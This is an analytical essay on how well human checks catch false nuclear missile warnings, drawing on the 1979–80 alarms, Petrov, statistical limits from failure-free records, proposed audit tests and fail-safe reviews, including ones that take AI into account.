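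The American law states that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. It specifically mentions the working of weapons systems, the validation of orders and the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action. These provisions protect the process of carrying out a president's orders, but they do not mention the sensors and software used to warn the president that an attack is under way.

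The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements between countries must turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. For warning systems, such a safeguard could require officers to have a direct feed that no learned classifier has filtered. Verifying it would be hard because governments closely guard their military uses of AI. But a country would have good reason to adopt this safeguard even without an agreement, since its own leaders would rely on the warning.

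## How to judge whether a human check works

People have caught every publicly known false missile warning before it led to a launch. Writers disagree about how much credit belongs to the officers and how much to luck, and the answer affects how far anyone should trust the next receiver.

### Judgement, organisation and luck

Hart and Goldwater wrote that in June 1980 the electronics produced false information, but "the human part correctly evaluated it and prevented any irrevocable reaction". Their best evidence is that officers at several command posts recognised the error within minutes, although nobody had prepared them for that fault. Defense Secretary Brown similarly told President Carter, in a memo on the Department of Defense's false alerts, that the human safeguards "have worked well", even though he was losing confidence in the computers.

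In *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, Huessy, a defence consultant, used the senators' findings to argue that claims of a near miss are "greatly exaggerated". He added that nobody he had met in nearly 40 years of nuclear seminars knew of a conference in which a president had to consider using nuclear weapons. This is weak evidence for the years after 1980, because participants in a secret conference might not mention it at a seminar. The senators' denial that war was close covered only the two June alarms.

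In *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan focused more on the organisations than on the officers, and compared two theories. Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, who studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers, argued that a well-run organisation can operate dangerous technology safely for long periods. Charles Perrow, who studied the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, argued that accidents are rare but inevitable in complex systems, and that backups can add to the complexity. Sagan found more support for Perrow's theory.

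The crash of a B-52 near Thule on 21 January 1968 is the strongest example of how a human check could be lost along with the system it checks. SAC kept a bomber flying near the radar station so that its crew could report whether the station was intact if the link failed. The bomber caught fire and crashed on the sea ice a few miles away with four nuclear bombs on board. There was no nuclear explosion. But if the plane had hit the station, SAC would have lost the radar and its backup observer at the same moment, as it would in an attack.

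Sagan also argued that organisations learn poorly from their mistakes. NORAD's separate test facility is a mixed example. Officials funded it only after the false alarm of November 1979, but according to Hart and Goldwater, they then completed the approvals in under two months instead of the usual 12 to 18. The senators were disturbed that four Air Force commands shared the management of missile warning, although they found no sign that this had contributed to the June alarms. Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* argues more broadly for examining management, because investigators of major accidents such as the loss of the space shuttle Columbia found organisational causes at least as important as technical ones.

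The main objection to Sagan's argument is that backups also exposed the errors of 1979 and 1980. According to a review of *The Limits of Safety*, he chose some of the more bizarre or notable events in American nuclear history. Such cases can show that backups sometimes cause trouble, but not whether they cause more than they prevent.

Pelopidas (2017) argues in *The unbearable lightness of luck* that overconfidence in people's ability to control nuclear weapons is itself dangerous. In his work on nuclear crises, he counts good outcomes that the safeguards did not produce as luck. Petrov's case is a good example. He doubted the alarm partly because the computer reported only five missiles, a number he had no influence over. If more clouds had reflected sunlight at the satellite, he would have lost his best reason for doubt.

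Luck played a smaller part in June 1980. It helped that the faulty circuit sent different numbers to different posts, but the direct feeds would have contradicted the warning even if the numbers had matched. A check deserves more credit if it would also have worked had the fault been slightly different. By that standard, the officers of 1980 had a better check than Petrov, although his judgement may have been just as good.

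Accounts of near misses can also overstate how much depended on luck or judgement. Podvig thinks the Soviet Union would not have launched in 1983 even if Petrov had confirmed the attack. Unal (2022), in a Chatham House paper on nuclear decision-making, notes that human judgement has frequently averted near misses, but people still dispute which cases were close calls.

### What a record without failures can show

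Four alarms reached a threat assessment conference in 1979 and the first half of 1980. All four were handled correctly, if that means officers recognised that no attack was under way before anyone took an irreversible step.

If the chance of failure is *p* for each alarm, the chance of handling *n* alarms correctly in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives the highest failure chance compatible with a record with no failures, at 95 percent confidence. For four alarms it is 53 percent, so officers who failed slightly more than half the time would still have had a 1 in 20 chance of getting all four right.

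| Alarms counted, all handled correctly | Number | Highest compatible failure chance per alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Threat assessment conferences | 4 | 53% |
| The same, without the real Soviet launch of March 1980 | 3 | 63% |
| The same, also without 3 June 1980 | 2 | 78% |
| Missile display conferences on possible threats | 147 | 2% |

There is a case for leaving out both of those conferences. The March launch was real, so officers had to judge where the missiles were going, not whether they existed. According to the senators, the duty officer called the 3 June conference to close an incident that everyone already considered a false alarm.

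The 147 lower-level conferences give a much better figure, but a failure chance of 2 percent would still mean one or two failures a year at the 1979 rate. Showing that officers fail less than once in 1,000 alarms would take almost 3,000 alarms without a failure, or about 1,500 years at two serious alarms a year.

These calculations assume that the alarms were alike and independent. The 147 conferences probably included many easy cases. Adding the 3,703 routine conferences would reduce the limit to under 0.1 percent, but only because officers had almost no opportunity to get those wrong. If the 147 came in groups of about ten with the same cause and clues, they would count as only about 15 independent trials, and the limit would rise to 18 percent.

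An alarm is also hard to score as simply a success or a failure. Hellman contrasts a cooling pump, which usually either works or has failed, with a crisis, which can be more or less severe. An auditor who counted unnecessary take-offs as failures would mark down 3 June 1980 because Pacific Command's airborne command post took off unnecessarily.

No real nuclear missile attack has tested whether the officers would accept a true warning, so the record sets no upper limit on the chance that they would wrongly dismiss one. Their perfect record also doesn't show that they could tell true warnings from false ones, because an officer who dismissed every alarm would have had the same record.

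The political scientist Andrew Bennett points out that lists of close calls will remain biased and incomplete because governments keep data secret. He expects the true number to be higher than the public one, so a more complete list would help set a lower bound on the risk. The missing cases could also include many errors that officers caught easily, and counting them would make the human check look better. The Soviet record is especially thin because officers other than Petrov may never have spoken about their alarms.

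If a false warning had caused a nuclear war, there might be no public archive left to record it, so survivors would tend to find no such war on record whether the risk had been tiny or fairly large. This matters less for smaller mistakes, such as an unnecessary take-off, which do leave evidence. In air defence, investigators can study both the errors that crews caught and the airliners and friendly jets they shot down.

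### An auditor's tests

The record can't show whether a human check works, so an auditor has to examine the check itself. The table lists five tests and the evidence for or against passing each one.

| Test | Evidence of a pass | Evidence of a fail |
|---|---|---|
| The receiver has a source that the fault cannot reach | Engineers corrupt one feed in a trial, and the other stays correct | Both displays show the same false data |
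| There is enough time to use it | Nearly all crews finish the check before the deadline in timed trials | The average crew finishes in time, but many do not |
| The receiver can say no without penalty | People who doubted a warning in good faith kept their posts, even when they were wrong | Reprimands follow refusals, or nobody dares to refuse |
| The receiver practises with injected false data | Crews catch unfamiliar faults and still accept simulated real attacks | Crews practise only standard attacks, or know which data are false |
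| Someone keeps a log of near misses | Dated entries give the cause and the repair, even for trivial errors | Staff estimate the number from memory |

The independent source is the most important, because without one, even a receiver with plenty of time and authority can only make a better guess. In 1980, SAC's duty officer would have passed this test for submarine-launched missiles, but only in part for intercontinental missiles, because he had no direct feed from the BMEWS radars. An auditor should repeat the test after every major software change, because a new program may merge previously separate feeds.

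A check can fail the second test even when its average time is short. In Barrett and colleagues' model, officers take 3.5 minutes on average to resolve an alarm, but with ten minutes available they would still fail to resolve about 6 percent of alarms in time. The timing should start when the receiver first sees the warning and end when someone with authority has acted on the receiver's answer.

Authority is harder to test, because a written right to refuse does not show what happens to people who use it. Petrov's superiors officially reprimanded him for mistakes in his logbook. To find out whether that was the real reason, an auditor would need to know how often they reprimanded other officers for similar mistakes. The auditor should also check whether doubting a true warning in an exercise hurt anyone's career. If it did, others will learn that passing a warning on is safer.

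Hart and Goldwater's worry about a real attack that follows stray data would make a good exercise. Engineers could inject obviously false missile counts, let the crew identify the fault, and then simulate a real attack through the sensor feeds. A crew that dismissed both would fail, even though its first answer was correct. But injecting data recreates the hazard of November 1979, so the engineers need to use a separate system or mark the test data reliably. A crew on a separate system knows that no real attack can appear there, so it will probably perform a little too well or be too relaxed.

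NORAD would have failed the last test, since it kept no log of its equipment's errors before June 1980. When three errors occurred in ten days, nobody could tell whether the equipment had become worse or the staff had forgotten similar earlier errors. An empty log doesn't pass the test either, because people may not be reporting small errors.

The investigations after June 1980 concentrated on the machines. Of the ten technical analyses that Hart and Goldwater listed, four examined tarnish on the pins of one chip, and only one, by MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, covered how people used the displays and procedures. The Joint Chiefs of Staff separately reviewed operational procedures. Less than a year after test data had set off a mass alarm, a contractor reported as a preliminary finding that test controls "appear excellent", which shows why an auditor should watch a procedure in use as well as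 read it.

### A worked example

Suppose a receiver stops 95 percent of false alarms but also dismisses 2 percent of true ones. If two serious false alarms arrive each year, the receiver would stop 19 of the 20 that arrive in a decade and pass one on.

The receiver would also dismiss 1 in 50 real attacks. At the calm-time base rate in the earlier Bayes example, that is one dismissed attack about every 14,000 years. The receiver would stop about 26,000 false alarms for each real attack dismissed, so the check would be worth having unless dismissing a real attack was more than 26,000 times as harmful as passing on a false alarm. At the crisis base rate, this threshold falls to about 260.

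The harm of passing on a false alarm depends on whether the next step is another check or a launch. Officers further up the chain should still be cautious about an alarm that this receiver has passed on. In calm times, the probability that it is true would rise from 0.18 percent to only about 3.4 percent. In the crisis example, it would rise from 15 to 78 percent, but only if the receiver spotted false alarms as well as in calm times.

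If a second receiver had the same error rates, made its errors independently of the first, and either receiver could stop a warning, the two would pass on only one false alarm every 200 years. But they would also dismiss about 4 percent of real attacks.

An auditor would struggle to confirm these rates from real alarms. This receiver would pass on no false alarms in about 36 percent of decades, so one such decade would prove little. Exercises are faster. To show with 95 percent confidence that the receiver stops at least 95 percent of false alarms, the auditor would need 59 false-alarm exercises without an error. To show with the same confidence that the receiver dismisses no more than 2 percent of true alarms, the auditor would need another 149 exercises, using true alarms, without an error. At one exercise a week, all 208 would take four years.

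Even then, the results would apply only to the faults and attacks the exercise writers had imagined. Simulated attacks would also be common in the exercises, while real ones are extremely rare, so a receiver might believe a warning more readily in an exercise than on an ordinary night.

### Fail-safe reviews and what governments publish

The closest current practice to such an audit is a nuclear fail-safe review. *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* describes these as periodic, comprehensive reviews to find weaknesses in a state's nuclear weapon systems. The paper is from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that campaigns for such reviews. A state can carry one out without negotiating with anyone.

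The United States completed its first nuclear failsafe review in 1992, led by former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick. Andreasen (2024), in *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe*, wrote that her committee authorised more than 50 steps to prevent unauthorised, accidental or mistaken nuclear use. NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) says the committee had its conclusions tested by outside experts and red teams, groups assigned to find flaws.

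The government released the report only with large parts removed. The best-documented result is that the Navy added coded locks to the weapons on its missile submarines, completing the work in 1996 or 1997. These locks help prevent an unauthorised launch, but they would not stop a president from ordering one because of a false warning. NTI found little public information on what the committee recommended for the rest of the command and control system.

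Congress ordered a new, similar independent review in a defence law for fiscal year 2022. The administration's Nuclear Posture Review that year expressly included the systems for tactical warning and attack assessment, according to Andreasen, so the review should have covered the warning chain. An NTI fact sheet also lists mistaken use after a false warning among the dangers it was meant to address.

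The reviewers finished in 2024 and officials briefed Congress. No findings appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers tested receivers with false data or whether anyone has acted on their recommendations. A related report, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD's Ability to Maintain Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (2025), is classified, and the Pentagon offers no redacted version.

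On 17 September 2026, Isabelle Williams of NTI called for new reviews that take account of AI. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), she argued that AI may undermine three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately. She also doubted that human control means much if leaders rely on AI-generated assessments or have too little time to do without them.

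Scharre and Depp (2026) describe a less urgent situation in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*. They say that putting AI into nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis and office work. The two accounts can be reconciled, because Williams includes intelligence analysis among the uses that could influence how leaders interpret a warning. A review would also be more useful before AI reaches the warning displays than afterwards, because engineers could still keep the direct feeds separate.

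As far as the public record shows, other countries have not gone beyond discussion. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe* reports workshops with non-governmental partners in China, India, Pakistan, France and Britain. The list does not include Russia. The workshops produced agreed summaries, but they were not reviews.

Governments have good reasons to hide weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. But they could publish how many exercises they ran, what share of injected errors the crews caught, how long the crews took, and whether anyone keeps a log, all without describing any weakness. Hart and Goldwater set a precedent with their unclassified report, which they submitted less than four months after the Senate asked for it.
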